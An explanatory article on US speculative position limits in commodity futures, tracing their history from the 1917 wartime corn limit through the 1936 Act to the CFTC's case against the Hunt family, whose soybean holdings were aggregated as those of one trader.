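# Speculative position limits in commodity markets and the rules for counting affiliated accounts as one trader

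## How futures positions work and what a position limit caps

A speculative position limit is the largest position that one trader may hold in a commodity's futures contracts without an exemption. In the United States, these limits cover commodities including grains, cotton, cattle, metals, oil and natural gas. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures markets, and the exchanges share the work of setting and enforcing them. Each limit is a number of contracts. Because a trader can hold contracts through several accounts, companies or partners, applying a limit requires deciding which holdings to add together. Regulators call adding them together aggregation.

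### Contracts, margin and open interest

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a commodity at a later date, at a price the two sides set when they make the deal. The exchange standardizes the other terms, which are the quality, quantity, delivery month and delivery place. One corn contract covers 5,000 bushels. The buyer is "long" and the seller is "short". If a trader buys one corn contract at $4.00 a bushel and the price rises to $4.20, the long gains $1,000 and the short loses $1,000.

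Neither the buyer nor the seller of a corn futures contract has to hold it until delivery. Under the definition in the CFTC's *Futures Glossary*, a trader can satisfy a contract by delivery or by offset, which means taking an equal and opposite contract for the same month. For example, a trader who is long one contract can exit the market by selling one for the same month. The trader doesn't have to find the original seller, because a clearing organization becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. A trader's position at a given moment is what the trader still holds after these purchases and sales cancel.

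To open a position, a trader deposits margin with a broker. Margin is security against losses, not part of the payment for the corn. After each trading session, the exchange's system revalues every contract at the new price and transfers the day's gains and losses between accounts, which is called marking to market. When losses reduce an account to a set minimum, the broker demands more money and closes the position if the trader doesn't provide it. The deposit is small relative to the value of the grain it controls. At a hypothetical deposit of $1,000 a contract, $3 million would cover 3,000 corn contracts, or 15 million bushels, worth $60 million at $4.00 a bushel.

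A market's size can be measured by volume, which is the number of contracts traded over a period, or by open interest, which is the number of contracts outstanding. Suppose Ann buys ten contracts from Bob, and neither held any before. Volume and open interest are both ten. Ann then sells her ten to Carl. Volume rises to 20, but open interest is still ten because Carl has taken Ann's place. If Carl then sells his ten to Bob, volume reaches 30 and open interest falls to zero.

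Hedgers use futures to offset a business risk. A farmer with corn in the field loses money if the price drops, so the farmer sells futures, and a gain on the short position then makes up for the loss on the crop. A miller who must buy corn in the spring buys futures to protect against a price rise. Speculators have no such business risk and trade to profit from a correct forecast of the price. Hedgers need speculators because farmers and millers seldom want to trade the same amount on the same day, and somebody has to take the other side. Limits have therefore never aimed to drive speculators out. In 2010, Congress listed "sufficient market liquidity for bona fide hedgers" among the goals of the limits, along with preventing corners, in section 6a of the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*.

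### Delivery and the corner

Every futures contract expires. The spot month is the period just before expiry, when delivery or final settlement is near, and the size of a trader's position matters most then.

In a contract with physical delivery, a short who has not offset the position by the delivery period notifies the clearing organization, which assigns the delivery to a long. The long pays and typically receives a document, such as a warehouse receipt, that gives title to grain in approved storage. The grain must be of a grade and in a location that the contract accepts. The CFTC gives the example of soybeans in Mississippi, which are well placed for export from the Gulf but cannot be used by a short who owes delivery in Chicago. The amount that qualifies is called the deliverable supply, and it can be a small part of a nation's crop. Other contracts settle in cash, with one side paying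 the other according to a price or index that the contract names.

In a corner, a trader exploits the fact that the shorts owe more of a commodity than they can find. The Chicago Board of Trade banned corners in 1868. Its rule, quoted in the CFTC's history of the period, described the practice as making contracts to buy a commodity and "then taking measures to render it impossible for the seller to fill ...", in order to extort money.

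Suppose the deliverable supply of corn is 10 million bushels, enough for 2,000 contracts. Over several months, a trader buys 1,500 contracts and 6 million bushels of the corn in the approved warehouses. When the spot month arrives, the trader declines to sell. The shorts now owe 7.5 million bushels, but only 4 million remain in other hands. They can try to ship in more corn, which takes time and money they may not have. Otherwise they must either buy the trader's corn and deliver it back or buy back their contracts, and in both cases the trader sets the price. A squeeze is a milder version of this, in which scarce supplies force shorts to buy back their contracts at rising prices.

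Limits therefore tighten as expiry approaches. Under the rule the CFTC adopted in 2020, a speculator may hold up to 57,800 corn contracts (289 million bushels) outside the spot month but only 1,200 (6 million bushels) within it, according to the agency's guide, *Position Limits for Derivatives*. The rule sets every spot-month limit at or below a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply. In the invented market above, a quarter would be 500 contracts, a third of what the cornerer held.

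Cash settlement prevents the classic corner because the shorts owe money rather than corn. However, if the underlying market is small, a trader with a large futures position can still move the price used for settlement, so cash-settled contracts may need a spot-month limit as well.

### A cap on holdings and a cap on trades

Section 4a of the Commodity Exchange Act, which authorizes the federal limits, covers more than market corners. It targets "excessive speculation" that causes "sudden or unreasonable fluctuations or unwarranted changes" in a commodity's price. To curb this, the CFTC may limit the "amounts of trading which may be done or positions which may be held". Limits on trading and limits on positions restrict different traders.

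A position limit caps how many contracts a trader holds, not how many the trader buys and sells. Under a cap on trades of 100 contracts a day, a trader could buy 100 contracts a day for 30 business days, sell none, and end with 3,000. That is a claim on 15 million bushels, in a market where the example above had only 10 million to deliver. A cap on holdings of 500 contracts would have stopped this trader after the fifth day. Another trader might buy 50 contracts and sell them again ten times in one day. This trader buys 500 contracts and sells 500, far over the daily cap on trades, but the cap on holdings would not restrict them because they never hold more than 50 and end the day with none.

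In 1921, Chester Morrill, an assistant US secretary of agriculture, told a Senate committee that the danger lay in "not so much the volume of trading as the volume of open trades" in one person's hands. Trading volume can matter too, because a rush of orders can move a price within hours, whatever position the trader holds at the end of the day. J. W. T. Duvel, who ran the federal office for grain futures, complained to senators in 1931 of individuals who did 8, 10 or even 15 percent of a day's business, and argued that one such seller could outweigh a thousand small buyers scattered across the country. Dan Berkovitz, then the CFTC's general counsel, records both pieces of testimony in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (2010).

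For four decades, the law used both position limits and daily trading limits. When Congress first passed section 4a in 1936, after a long fight over grain speculation, the text allowed limits only on "the amount of trading" (quoted in Berkovitz, 2010, *Background on Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption*). Regulators read this broadly, and in December 1938 they set a position limit of two million bushels for each grain (400 contracts of today's size) and a daily trading limit of the same amount. Because the two limits were equal, a trader could still build a full position in one day. The daily limit did restrict traders who bought and sold heavily within a day, or who wanted to switch from the maximum long position to the maximum short, which meant selling four million bushels and now took two days.

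The statute referred to trading but the rule limited positions, so a fraud in the salad oil business in the 1960s raised doubts about whether the government could enforce its position limits. Congress amended the statute in 1968 to cover both. In 1979 the CFTC repealed every daily trading limit. The statute still allows new ones and forbids excess trades and excess positions in separate clauses, but after the repeal the limits that applied in practice were those on positions.

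In a 1980 proposal that Berkovitz quotes, the CFTC argued that "a trader's net position has a continued effect on price" and that a large enough position affects the market by itself. This is an empirical claim, which the CFTC stated as a belief without a measurement to support it. The agency also worried about forced selling, an argument that follows from how margin works. A trader who holds 3,000 long contracts and cannot meet a margin call has to sell them quickly, which lowers the price and triggers margin calls for everyone else who is long. A position limit reduces the number of contracts a trader would have to sell in this situation.

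### Levels, exemptions and aggregation

The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2013), a proposal to revise the rules, lists the three parts that a limit on holdings needs: its level, the exemptions from it, and the rules for deciding which accounts and positions a person must add together.

The level of a position limit is the number of contracts it allows, such as 1,200 in corn. Exemptions exist because the limit would otherwise restrict traders it isn't meant to restrict. For example, a grain company with 10 million bushels of corn in store as the spot month begins must be short 2,000 contracts to protect the corn's full value. A limit of 1,200 would leave 4 million bushels exposed to a fall in price, even though the company has the grain to deliver and poses little threat to anybody. Congress therefore exempted bona fide hedges from the start. These are positions that offset a commercial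 risk in the physical commodity.

A trader can get around a position limit by using several accounts, unless the rules aggregate them and count them as one. Ten accounts at the limit hold ten times the limit, which in corn is 12,000 contracts, or 60 million bushels. When the limit is a quarter of the deliverable supply, five accounts at the limit, which cost little to open, can claim more grain than anyone can deliver. Arthur Cutten, the best-known grain speculator of the interwar years, kept 32 accounts in the names of friends and relatives. None held more than 495,000 bushels, at a time when the government required a report on any position over 500,000. Cutten was evading a reporting rule, since there was no federal position limit yet, but the same method would also defeat a limit that didn't aggregate accounts.

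Section 4a counts the positions of anyone whom a person "directly or indirectly" controls as that person's own, and it treats two or more people who act under an "expressed or implied agreement or understanding" as one. The CFTC has added an ownership test with a threshold of 10 percent. Combining too few accounts invites evasion, but combining too many restrains traders who act independently. For example, two fund managers whose firms have the same owner may have to share one limit even if they never speak and bet against each other. Much of the argument over aggregation has been about which accounts to combine.

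### Who does what

Section 4a contains Congress's standard for position limits, and the CFTC, which Congress created in 1974, sets the federal limits themselves. The agency also defines what counts as a hedge, writes the aggregation rules and brings cases against violators. Its 2020 rule covers 25 core contracts. Nine, all for farm commodities such as corn, wheat, soybeans and cotton, have federal limits throughout the life of the contract. The other 16, which include gold, crude oil and natural gas, have federal limits only in the spot month.

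Outside the spot month, an exchange must set either its own limit or an accountability level for those 16 contracts. A trader who exceeds an accountability level has not broken a rule, but the exchange may ask what the position is for and may order the trader to stop adding to it or to reduce it. Where a federal limit exists, the exchange's limit may not be higher. Exchanges also take applications for exemptions and discipline traders who break their limits, and the CFTC can bring its own action over a breach of an exchange limit it has approved.

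Clearing brokers, legally called futures commission merchants, accept traders' orders, hold their margin and carry their accounts. The government relies on these firms to see who holds large positions. According to the CFTC, clearing members have had to report the position of every trader above a set size each day since June 1923. But a broker's books show only the accounts that the broker carries. Cutten's 32 accounts were held at seven firms, and no single account was large enough to require a report.

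## 1917 to 1976: how the United States came to cap single traders' grain holdings

The first federal limit on futures trading came during the First World War. Under the Food Control Act of 1917, the government suspended trading in wheat futures, and Herbert Hoover's Food Administration persuaded the trade to accept a voluntary limit of 500,000 bushels on corn futures (100 contracts of today's size). *Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption, Brief Legislative History* (Berkovitz, 2009) quotes Hoover telling a House committee in 1921 that the market had seen no manipulation in that period and "no substantial interference with the normal processes of the hedging market". His testimony is weak evidence because he was judging his own agency's work in a wartime market.

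Hoover also argued that small speculators' trades cancel out, because some buy while others sell. The danger, he thought, begins "when a preponderant amount is handled by one hand", because that trader can then use the position to manipulate the price. On this theory, a large position does harm only if its holder intends to manipulate the price. Two government reports dropped the requirement of intent in 1926.

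### The failed bill of 1921

A cap on each speculator was a moderate proposal for its time. Campbell (1958), in *Trading in Futures Under the Commodity Exchange Act*, counts more than 200 bills to regulate or prohibit futures trading between 1884 and 1922. When grain prices collapsed after the war, many farmers blamed short sellers and asked for the wartime limits back. In May 1921 the House passed a bill that would have made exchanges limit speculative trading as a condition of their federal license. The Senate rejected that requirement, and Congress passed the Future Trading Act without it in August.

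The Supreme Court struck down the Act's main provisions in 1922 because Congress had used its taxing power to regulate. Congress replaced the Act within months with the Grain Futures Act, which rested on the power over interstate commerce and also set no limits. But the new law led to a Grain Futures Administration inside the Department of Agriculture, which collected daily reports on large traders. Those reports supplied the evidence for the later limits.

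### The wheat market of 1925

Wheat rose from about $1.10 a bushel in June 1924 to more than $2.00 at the end of January 1925, then fell by over 50 cents in March. The Senate asked for an investigation, and Hoffman (1941) describes its findings in *Grain Prices and the Futures Market*. Hoffman, who had worked with the Grain Futures Administration since 1924, was not a neutral observer.

Thousands of speculators probably traded wheat futures in those months, but only 302 reached a position of 100,000 bushels. Together, these 302 held 32.8 percent of all long positions and 12.8 percent of all short positions. The important changes in the group's holdings came from eight traders who each held two million bushels or more at some point.

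Five of the eight changed their positions by at least two million bushels between one day's close and the next. Hoffman lists 17 such changes on 15 days. On March 13, for example, one trader sold three million bushels and the price fell more than 14 cents, but on February 27 another sold 3.6 million and the price rose by a cent. The price moved in the same direction as the trading on 12 of the 15 days. If the price had been equally likely to move either way each day, 12 or more matches would occur about 2 percent of the time.

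Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but that doesn't show whether the traders caused the price changes. Hoffman considered whether the five traders had simply foreseen the changes, and gave two reasons for doubting it. A trader who foresaw a fall would have sold a day earlier, at a better price. And four of the five misjudged the period as a whole, which would be surprising if they were skilled forecasters. But the traders may instead have sold because bad news had just arrived or because the price was already falling. Daily figures can't distinguish either case from a fall that the traders caused.

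Hoffman's description of the trading floor still makes the causal story plausible. A large order can set off a price rise that the trader did not intend. For example, a broker with an order to buy 500,000 bushels might bid for 50,000, fill that, and keep bidding. Unless equal offers appear at the same moment, the price has to rise. Word spreads that a big house is buying. Some traders buy to profit from the rise, others who meant to sell raise their asking prices, and those who sell short into the rise run out of money to sell more.

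The price did not always move with large speculators' holdings. The 302 speculators' combined holdings peaked on January 12, 1925, but the price kept rising until January 28 because smaller traders kept buying. Hoffman concluded that heavy trading over a short time can move the price, and that small traders can offset the effect if enough of them take the other side.

A follow-up study covering October 1925 to April 1926 found a correlation of 0.69 between the wheat price and the combined position of eight leading speculators. The correlation was -0.74 between the price and the position of customers at 15 firms that served mainly small and medium-sized traders. The second figure adds little to the first, because every contract has a buyer and a seller, and when large speculators buy, small speculators must sell if hedgers don't. Two series that drift over six months can also correlate strongly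 without either causing the other.

### Size without intent

The Grain Futures Administration sent its findings on 1925 to the Senate in June 1926. It called most of the wide price swings "largely artificial" and blamed heavy trading by a few professional speculators. It also reported finding no concerted action to manipulate the market.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a similar view in the same year, in the last volume of a long study of the grain trade. It concluded that a very large trader, "whether influenced by a desire to manipulate or not", can disturb the market and hurt producers and consumers. The FTC wrote that "limitation of the individual open interest is the most important point", meaning a cap on one trader's open contracts. Both bodies recommended a rule that would require the government to prove the size of a position but not its purpose, and a federal court later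 read the law that way.

According to Berkovitz, the two-million-bushel figure in the 1925 findings became the basis for a series of proposed limits. The evidence for that exact number was weak because Hoffman's list contains only trades of two million bushels or more, so it cannot show whether trades of one million also moved prices.

### The grain trade's objections

Grain merchants and exchanges had fought limits since 1921. B. L. Hargis, president of the Kansas City Board of Trade, told senators that any legislation would reduce speculation so much "as to make hedging a most difficult thing". Julius Barnes, a grain exporter, warned Congress against "the phantom hope" that manipulation had caused the fall in prices and that a law could stop it.

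Supporters answered the first objection with Hoover's account of the corn market and with an exemption for hedgers. The FTC reasoned that hedges are "self-limiting" in quantity, since a merchant has only so much grain to protect. That reply covered the hedgers' own positions, but Hargis's point was about the speculators who take the other side. The 1925 figures are a better answer. A limit of two million bushels would have restrained eight people, two of whom switched from long to short and back 11 times each in three and a half months. Hedgers could hardly have relied on those two to carry a risk for a season.

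The grain trade was largely right about prices. Wheat fell from about $2.00 in January 1925 to just over 40 cents in November 1932. Hoffman attributes the decline mostly to changes in supply and the general fall in prices after 1929, and less to trade barriers and forces within the futures market. Campbell notes that the FTC found no evidence that selling futures without owning the grain had depressed prices in the long run. The government's experts had thus rejected the farmers' main complaint, but they still wanted limits because of price swings over days and weeks.

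The exchanges also argued that they should make any rules themselves. In April 1936 a Senate committee asked C. D. Sturtevant of the Chicago Board of Trade why the board would give almost unlimited power to one of its own committees but refuse defined power to a federal agency. Sturtevant replied, "We think we can do a better job."

By 1934, the exchanges were losing the debate over position limits. Senator Arthur Capper had introduced bills for limits in every Congress from 1925 to 1931, and in 1934 President Roosevelt asked Congress to eliminate "unnecessary, unwise, and destructive speculation" as far as possible. Berkovitz attributes this shift to the Depression and the failure of both exchanges and government to restrain a few famous traders. Arthur Cutten used 32 accounts to hide large positions from the government and was at one point short about seven million bushels of wheat. The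 Supreme Court rejected the government's case against him in 1936 because the 1922 law didn't cover past violations.

### The 1936 Act and the 1938 order

In the *Commodity Exchange Act* of 1936, Congress assigned the setting of limits to a commission made up of three cabinet members, the secretaries of agriculture and commerce and the attorney general. The commission was to set whatever limits it found necessary "to diminish, eliminate, or prevent" the burden that excessive speculation placed on commerce. The word "prevent" allowed the commission to act before any harm had occurred, and Berkovitz reports that it never made a finding of actual harm when it set a limit.

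The sentence that granted this power mentioned only trading, but the next paragraph covered both trading and positions. It made it unlawful to buy or sell more than a set amount in a business day, or to make a trade that left a person with a net long or short position above the limit. The Act did not separately ban holding such a position.

Congress exempted bona fide hedging and defined it narrowly. Sales of futures qualified up to the amount of the same commodity that the seller owned or had bought, and purchases qualified up to the amount that the buyer had sold. A farmer could also count the crop expected within the next 12 months on owned or leased land, and a processor could count a reasonable hedge against products made from the commodity. The commission could choose to exempt spreads, in which a trader is long in one month or market and short in another.

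In December 1938 the commission set both the position limit and the daily trading limit at two million bushels for wheat, corn, oats, barley, rye, flaxseed and grain sorghums. The position limit applied to any one delivery month and also to all months combined, so a trader couldn't hold more by spreading purchases over several months. A trader with offsetting positions on two exchanges could hold up to three million bushels across all months on one of them. In the order, this exception covered positions "held or controlled by any one person", an early form of the control test.

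The same two-million-bushel limit was much looser in wheat than in corn. Open contracts in Chicago averaged 113.4 million bushels in wheat and 56 million in corn from 1923 to 1938, according to Hoffman. Two million bushels was therefore 1.8 percent of the wheat market and 3.6 percent of the corn market.

The commission later added limits for cotton (1940), soybeans (1951) and several other farm products. The cotton limit was at first 30,000 bales for each delivery month. In October 1946, forced sales from two large speculative accounts helped bring down the market, and the commission then applied the 30,000-bale limit to all months combined. According to the CFTC's history of the period, the Act gave the commission no power to make exchanges set their own limits. Some exchanges did so voluntarily, and by 1975 they had limits on 23 contracts.

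### Two early cases

In July 1952, the Department of Agriculture brought a test case against Corn Products Refining Company under the narrow definition of hedging. The company had bought futures against expected sales of corn products, sales with no agreed price, and sales to its own subsidiaries. On April 11, 1952, it was net long about 3.65 million bushels of corn, when the limit was two million.

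In December 1954 the department's judicial officer ruled that part of the company's claimed hedge was not a hedge, and that the company had exceeded the limit. The penalty was only a one-day trading suspension, because "honest differences of opinion may exist" on questions that no court had settled. The dispute was over the definition of a hedge, not an attempt to move the price. Campbell notes that when the company appealed, the court held that Congress's power over commerce covers all futures trading. In 1956 Congress widened the exemption to cover some hedges of anticipated business.

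The department charged that in 1951 Cargill, a large grain firm, had moved oat positions between its own books and those of its wholly owned Canadian subsidiary, so that speculative holdings looked like hedges. Cargill settled in 1954. It accepted a ban on trading oat futures for most of the rest of the year and agreed to treat all its subsidiaries' and affiliates' positions as its own. The 1936 Act had forbidden excess trading "directly or indirectly" but had no rule for counting positions across related companies, so the settlement set one for Cargill.

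### Why only the position limit survived

When the CFTC took over from the cabinet commission in 1975, it kept the existing position limits on farm commodities. The next year, an advisory committee told the agency that position limits were of little use and recommended replacing them with closer market monitoring, especially as contracts expired. The agency's own economists disagreed in 1977. They wrote that "sufficiently large positions and trades can become a perceptible market factor" and recommended position limits for markets that large speculators could unduly influence.

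The CFTC repealed the daily limits in 1979. Berkovitz records the repeal but not the agency's reasons. One possible reason is that the daily limit was as large as the position limit, so it did not slow a speculator building a long position from zero.

Repealing the daily trading limit removed the rule that best fitted the 1925 evidence, which mostly concerned large trades in a single day. Fourteen of the 17 trades on Hoffman's list exceeded two million bushels, and the daily limit would have barred all fourteen. A position limit of two million bushels alone still lets a trader shift four million between one close and the next, by going from the maximum long position to the maximum short. Only one trade on the list was larger than that, a sale of 5.7 million bushels on January 21.

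Position limits could have been dropped, as the daily limits were. The CFTC did not reject the committee's advice to replace position limits until 1980, after the crisis in the silver market, which had had no federal limit.

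## 1976 to 1981: the Hunt family's soybeans and who counts as one trader

Two years after the CFTC took over the farm limits, it went to court to enforce one against the Hunt family of Texas. Nelson Bunker and William Herbert Hunt, sons of the oil billionaire H. L. Hunt, began buying soybean futures in the middle of 1976. By April 1977 they, five of their children and a family company held contracts for more than 23 million bushels. The limit was three million bushels per trader. The CFTC did not accuse any of the eight of exceeding the limit alone, so the case depended on whether they counted as one trader.

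A federal appeals court in Chicago ruled in January 1979 that the Hunts counted as one trader. Judge Swygert wrote the opinion in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al* (1979) for himself and one colleague. The third judge, Howard Markey, accepted the finding of a violation but called the evidence of an agreement "feeble" and dissented on most of the remedies.

### Eight limits or one

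The soybean limit had risen from one million bushels in 1951 to two million in 1953 and three million (600 contracts) in 1971. It applied to a trader's net position (purchases minus sales) in each delivery month and in all months combined. Eight unconnected traders could therefore have held a net 24 million bushels together. On April 14, 1977, the family held about 10.8 million bushels for delivery in May, 7.7 million for July and 5.2 million for August, or 23.7 million in all.

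The eight held uneven amounts, though those figures look as if each had filled a separate limit. Each brother had held three million bushels since August 1976. The first purchases for Nelson Bunker Hunt's children were much smaller, at 750,000 bushels for his son Houston and 250,000 for each of three daughters. Markey notes that some of the family's holdings never approached the limit.

Spreads probably account for the rest of the total. The brothers bought contracts for old-crop soybeans, from the 1976 harvest, and sold contracts for the new crop, due in the autumn of 1977. Under a net limit, a trader could be long three million bushels in each of May, July and August and short six million bushels of the new crop, for a net long position of three million. The opinion doesn't break down the April total by holder, but neither the majority nor Markey describes any of the eight holders as over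 the limit alone.

Spreads could not bring the family as a whole within the limit. Its May contracts alone were more than three times what one trader could hold in a single month, and sales of the new crop did not reduce that figure.

Markey considered the holding small, at less than 2 percent of all soybean contracts after subtracting the new-crop sales. But according to an Associated Press report in The Emporia Gazette (1977), the CFTC's complaint put the family's contracts at roughly a third of the soybeans that the government expected the country to have left in August. The complaint's comparison is more relevant to a possible corner, because a short who owes soybeans in August cannot deliver beans that are still in the field. It overstates the pressure in any one month because the contracts came due in three different months, but it also understates the pressure because only part of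 the country's soybeans qualified for delivery in Chicago.

The CFTC never charged the family with manipulation, although its complaint warned that the holdings "threaten disruption of the market" and Time described the charge as, in effect, attempting to corner soybeans. According to Markey, the agency conceded in court that the family's trading had no effect on the market and posed no threat to it.

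### The evidence of an agreement

The trial judge, Frank McGarr, inferred an agreement from the way the family traded and kept its records. By January 1977 each brother had built a position of three million bushels for March delivery, through purchases that matched almost exactly in date and size. Over the next six weeks, the brothers each made eight transactions on the same days, through the same broker, with nearly identical quantities and prices. Shared advice, which might lead two brothers who run a company together to trade alike, is a less convincing explanation for eight matches in a row, because both would have had to act on it on the same day and in nearly the same amount every time.

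The accounts of Nelson Bunker Hunt's children are stronger evidence. On February 25, when both brothers were at the limit, he ordered 750,000 bushels of May soybeans in Houston's name. On March 3 he ordered another 750,000 and divided them equally among accounts he had opened for his daughters. The children's bank accounts held too little to pay for the purchases, so he made them short-term, interest-free loans. The children had not opened the trading accounts, placed the first orders or arranged the financing. A trader at the limit who uses his own money to buy more in someone else's name gets a larger position than the limit allows.

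The link between William Herbert Hunt and his son Douglas was looser. On March 1 the father and his wife transferred their interests in Hunt Holdings, the family company in the case, to their three sons. Less than a week later Douglas began to buy July soybeans, personally and through Hunt Holdings, whose trading he controlled. His father advanced part of the money. The opinion doesn't describe the father placing Douglas's orders, which would be stronger evidence of joint trading than the loan.

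Charles Mercer, an employee of the brothers' Hunt Energy Corporation, prepared reports that combined the two brothers' holdings and their unrealized profits and losses. Once the children began to trade, the report sent to Nelson Bunker Hunt included their transactions too. A person who wanted to manage all the accounts as one position would need a report like this. Markey replied that the reports recorded trades only after they were made, so they could not show that anyone had planned the trades together.

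Markey also pointed to evidence that the Hunts traded independently. Some of the children sold when their fathers bought, and the family had presented extensive evidence of different trading patterns. Unlike Arthur Cutten, who had evaded the reporting rule, the Hunts had also reported all their trades to the CFTC on time, and the CFTC built its complaint from those reports. This is good evidence that they weren't hiding anything, but it has little bearing on whether they traded together.

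The evidence was more direct in two earlier family cases that Markey cites. In *Kent v. Hardin* (1970), a father-in-law controlled the trading and a letter recorded an agreement to trade identically. In *United States v. Cohen* (1971), a criminal case, a father met with his family daily to discuss strategy, placed and financed every trade, forged his sons' signatures and kept all the funds in his own account. The Hunt case involved no such letter or forgery. McGarr called it the "first clear cut application" of the soybean rule to family trading.

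The appeals court asked whether McGarr's inferences were reasonable rather than weighing the evidence afresh, and even Markey agreed that they were not clearly wrong. The decision therefore establishes that this combination of facts was enough. The court did not say whether matching trades or a combined report would have been enough alone.

### Control, agreement and intent

Section 4a let the CFTC add the family's positions together on the basis of either control or an express or implied agreement. By Markey's account, the CFTC alleged neither control nor an express agreement, which left only an implied agreement.

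Some of the evidence fits poorly with an implied agreement. Nelson Bunker Hunt's children had no knowledge or experience of commodity trading and took no part in the first purchases in their names. This is good evidence that he controlled their accounts at the start, but it does little to show that they had agreed to anything. Swygert nevertheless wrote of the younger generation's "complicity". The agreement ground had practical advantages for the CFTC, which could use it to link the two brothers, though neither obviously controlled the other, and to cover all eight parties without proving who had directed each trade.

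The Hunts argued that a violation requires intent, either to affect prices or to exceed the limit. The court found neither requirement in the statute or its history, and it quoted a 1968 Senate report under which an excess position can break the law "regardless of how or when or for what purpose such position was created". The government therefore had to prove only that the traders were acting together and that their combined position exceeded the limit. Because it did not have to prove a motive or an effect on the price, the CFTC could concede that prices had not moved and still win. The Federal Trade Commission had recommended a rule of this kind in 1926.

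Markey thought the majority had gone too far. He argued that people cannot act in concert without knowing it, so an agreement must involve some knowledge. Otherwise the government could add up any two traders' positions after the fact and call the total a violation.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the majority did not claim that people can agree to trade together without knowing it. It ruled that the government need not prove an intent to move prices or to exceed the limit, but it never explained what Houston or his sisters had to understand before their positions counted as part of an agreement. That omission matters in other cases too, because strangers who read the same crop forecast may buy on the same day, and a court that infers agreement from conduct needs a way to tell them from partners.

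### The challenge to the limit itself

The family also challenged the three-million-bushel limit. It argued that the Commodity Exchange Authority, the Department of Agriculture office that set the limit in 1971, had never analyzed whether larger changes in big traders' positions accompanied larger price changes. The Hunts said there was no such relationship and cited two studies, an expert witness and a CFTC commissioner who had questioned the limit.

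The court considered only whether the agency had acted arbitrarily on the evidence it had in 1971, and did not decide who was right about prices. Most of the Hunts' material was not part of the 1971 record, and the court reasoned that if violators could bring new studies to every enforcement case, every limit would always be open to challenge. The Callander Report was part of the record, and the Hunts quoted passages from it that played down the dangers of large trades. The court answered that the agency had written the report to justify a higher limit, so it would naturally not dwell on those dangers. It found "ample evidence" for the rule elsewhere in the record. The ruling protects the CFTC's power to set a limit, but it is not evidence that three million bushels was the right number or that the limit kept prices steadier.

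### Publication, injunction and disgorgement

In mid-April 1977, the CFTC told the family by letter that it could count their positions together. Two weeks later, on April 28, it asked the trial court to make the family liquidate everything above three million bushels, forbid future violations, and order the family to surrender any illegal profits. A judge soon barred the Hunts from taking delivery of more than three million bushels of May soybeans, but McGarr later lifted a restraining order so that the family could complete its existing contracts.

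On the day it sued, the CFTC published the family's positions. The statute let it release "the full facts", including traders' names, of any trading that it judged disrupted the market or tended to. Publication can hurt a large trader even if no court orders a sale. When other traders learn that someone holds 23 million bushels and may soon have to sell 20 million, they have a reason to sell first. Markey complained that the CFTC's "rush to the press" and its effect on the market had practically forced the family to hold its contracts to completion.

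The Hunts sued for damages over the disclosure. In May McGarr ordered the CFTC to stop publishing, but he withdrew the order in September, and the appeals court found nothing left to decide on that point. All three judges rejected the damages claim. Congress had not allowed such suits against the agency, and the officials were immune because publication was part of their job. The CFTC could thus use publication as a sanction before any judge had found a violation, and the Hunts could not recover their losses if the agency had been wrong.

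The appeals court reversed McGarr's ruling on the injunction. The CFTC had to show a reasonable likelihood of future violations, and McGarr had found that it had shown none. The majority disagreed because the family had acted systematically, kept its positions until the contracts ended, insisted that it had done nothing wrong, and would probably trade soybeans again. The injunction was also to cover the children, because they had the money to become large traders.

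Markey's answer is partly persuasive. Defendants who believe they are innocent will say so, particularly in a case that the trial judge regarded as the first of its kind. The family had held its contracts to the end with McGarr's permission, and by October 1977 its combined holdings were under three million bushels. The same appeals court had upheld an earlier refusal of an injunction in May 1977, on facts that in Markey's view had not changed. His case is weaker on the children's accounts. If a father reaches his own limit and then orders more in his son's name, that is some evidence that he might do it again.

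The court sent the question of profits back to McGarr. The statute didn't mention disgorgement, but the majority held that courts could order it under their general powers, since a violator who keeps the profits has little reason to obey. The majority left open whether anyone could calculate the amount, and what should happen to the money if nobody could identify the victims.

Markey argued that there were no illegal profits. Since the excess holdings had not raised the price, the family sold at the same price it would have received if it had obeyed the limit. But profit also depends on the number of contracts. Suppose a trader with a limit of 600 contracts holds 1,000, and dry weather raises the price by 10 cents a bushel. The 400 contracts over the limit earn the trader an extra $200,000, even though the trader had no effect on the price.

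His practical objection is harder to answer. Contracts for the same month are interchangeable, so nobody can say which ones a trader sold and which remained. The problem is worse when eight holders share one limit. If two brothers each hold three million bushels but may hold only three million together, someone must decide whose contracts were the excess. The brothers may have bought at different prices, so the profit on the excess depends on that choice. McGarr had thought a fair formula was impossible.

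### How a family obeys a joint limit

Markey's sharpest objection to the injunction was about how the Hunts could comply with it. To keep the family's combined position within three million bushels, as the court wanted, someone had to know what all eight held. But by Markey's account, McGarr had found a violation on two grounds, Mercer's combined reports and instances in which family members had not used independent judgment. The majority did not explain how the Hunts could obey the injunction without keeping the same kind of record.

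For the Hunts, the difficulty was mostly practical. Once a court had ruled that the eight of them were one trader, a combined report could not make their legal position any worse. They still had to decide how to share the limit of three million bushels, and a daughter who wanted to buy 250,000 would first have to ask what her uncle held. The CFTC received reports on all their trades and could add them up, but only after the trades were made, too late to help the family avoid a violation.

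The objection has more force for people whom no court has yet judged. Relatives who trade independently have separate limits and no need to compare positions. But if they are unsure whether the CFTC would count them as one trader, the cautious course is to track their total, which creates evidence that they act together. A combined report can therefore be either a tool for running several accounts as one or a precaution against breaking a limit. Precaution is an implausible explanation in the Hunts' case, since the reports showed totals far above three million bushels and the family kept buying. A court could tell the two uses apart by asking what the traders did with the report, but the majority just listed it among the facts that proved the violation. The CFTC issued a general policy statement on aggregation later in 1979.

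### The settlement

While the appeal was pending, the CFTC opened a second case against the same eight parties before its own administrative judge. It wanted fines and a suspension from trading, which in its view only the agency could impose. The Hunts asked the courts to stop this case. Judge Swygert (1979), writing for the majority in *Nelson Bunker Hunt v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, ruled that the family had to wait for the agency's decision and could then appeal. Markey agreed with the Hunts that the CFTC was trying the same facts twice.

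The dispute ended in July 1981, when the Hunts settled for a $500,000 fine. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Hunts of Texas agree to $500,000 soybean fine*, the penalty was the largest in the CFTC's history, but after 51 months of litigation the agency failed to recover any of the Hunts' profits. The newspaper reported no trading ban. Nelson Bunker Hunt later accepted a ban from all commodity trading, but the Los Angeles Times' *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1989) links that ban to a settlement over silver.

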